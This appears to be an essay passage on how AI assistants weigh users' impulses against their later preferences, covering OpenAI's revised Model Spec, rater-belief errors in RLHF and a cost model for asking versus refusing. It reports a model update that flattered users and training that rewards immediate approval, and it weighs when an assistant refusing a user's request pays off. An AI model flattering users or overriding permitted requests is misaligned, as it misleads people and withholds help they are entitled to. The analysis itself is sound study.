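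In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that bears most directly on conflicting wishes. According to the passage, a model can fail by following instructions literally or chasing immediate approval, and it can also fail by privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which risks paternalism.

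OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think more carefully. It gives the example of an angry email that the sender might regret. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

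Under that last rule, even a model that correctly inferred a person's considered preferences wouldn't have permission to act on them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the revision, gives a reason. If models decided which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a related aim, to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

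The two companies agree on most of this. Both let the long-run view influence what the assistant brings up, and both normally leave the decision to the person typing. They differ mainly in emphasis. Anthropic asks its model to care about a user's flourishing and to weigh it, while OpenAI defines the limits of its model's role more exactly. Either assistant would probably mention the partygoer's promise and then help with directions to the party.

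Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. The angry email example is open to the same complaint, because most people have regretted sending one and waiting an hour usually does no harm. The party is harder, because waiting an hour means missing some of it, and plenty of people would go and never regret it.

### What raters reward

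Written guidance affects people only as far as training makes a model follow it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) points to an earlier gap, an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively, although the Spec forbade it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

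Training a model on people's ratings can raise the same problem as the video feed. People usually rate an answer right after reading it, before they have sent the email or missed the deadline it concerns, so the rating records how the answer felt at the time. If training rewards high ratings, the model learns to serve people's immediate wishes, even if its makers have asked for something else.

Ratings also depend on what the rater believes about the system. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, so a rater who assumes the car drives perfectly will prefer it. Training on that preference will then teach an imperfect driver to take the road along the cliff.

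They make the point exact with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one. After the risky action, the system must choose again, and gets +10 if it chooses well and −10 if it doesn't. Suppose it will choose well 40 per cent of the time. The risky action is then worth

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2

so the safe one is better. A rater who thinks the system always chooses well values the risky action at 10 and approves of it. The rater wants exactly what a well-informed rater wants and still gives feedback that makes the system worse.

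Dandekar and colleagues proved that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ (here the size of the error, not a discount factor), the trained system performs at most δ/(1 − γ) worse than the best that training could have achieved. With γ = 0.9, an error of 2 reduces performance by at most 20. The proof assumes that raters make no random errors and that the trained system's behaviour is consistent with every rating. In a study with human raters, the researchers also found that changing people's beliefs about a system's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

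Errors in judging how long a task will take could enter training the same way. Suppose a rater compares two project plans written by an assistant, one estimated to take two weeks and the other five. A rater who believes the shorter estimate will choose that plan, and the assistant will learn to write optimistic plans. Nobody seems to have tested this. Raters could also err in the other direction, since observers in the 1994 tutorial study overestimated how long other people would take.

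### Asking, delaying and refusing

An assistant can do harm by acting on a person's impulse or by overruling it, but it also has gentler options. Suppose someone tells it to send an angry email. Sending the email does them 30 units of harm if they will regret it, and refusing does them 20 if they won't. Asking "Are you sure?" does 1 unit of harm in either case, because it is annoying, but half of those who would regret the email change their minds when asked.

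Refusing is better than sending only if

30 × chance of regret > 20 × (1 − chance of regret)

which requires a chance of regret above 40 per cent. Asking is better than simply sending if

15 × chance of regret > 1

or about 7 per cent. An assistant that is quite unsure what the person wants can therefore justify a question long before it can justify a refusal. The annoyance adds up, though. If the assistant asks about every email, and people regret only one in fifty, the questions do more harm than good.

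These figures use later regret as the standard, which already favours the later self. Leaving the decision to the person doesn't quite avoid the problem, because the assistant must choose when to ask. Someone who would have picked the house a week earlier will pick the party when asked at the door with their coat on. Both companies' guidance concentrates on the moment of the request, when a present-biased person will still choose on impulse after a pause for thought. A pause helps with anger, which fades in an hour, but it helps less with a party that starts in ten minutes.

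The information that companies collect also biases them toward serving users' impulses. A user whom an assistant has overruled will complain at once, while a user whose impulses it has served may come back every day and be counted as satisfied. Companies will therefore probably notice paternalism sooner than the opposite mistake. Davey reports Evans's hope for systems that help people "better pursue our long-term preferences", which would sometimes mean suggesting things that seem bad at first. A company that measures immediate approval would train its assistant not to make such suggestions.

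Asking in advance partly solves this problem. On a calm day, the person could tell the assistant how firmly to hold them to a plan, with a reminder, a ten-minute delay or a fine, and which events should release them from it. For example, they might want to postpone cleaning if a friend is in town for only one night. The earlier wish then has some weight, but new information can still override it. As with the gym contracts, though, signing up once is weak evidence that the person wants to be held to anything, so the assistant should ask again after the person first breaks a plan and again after it first enforces one.
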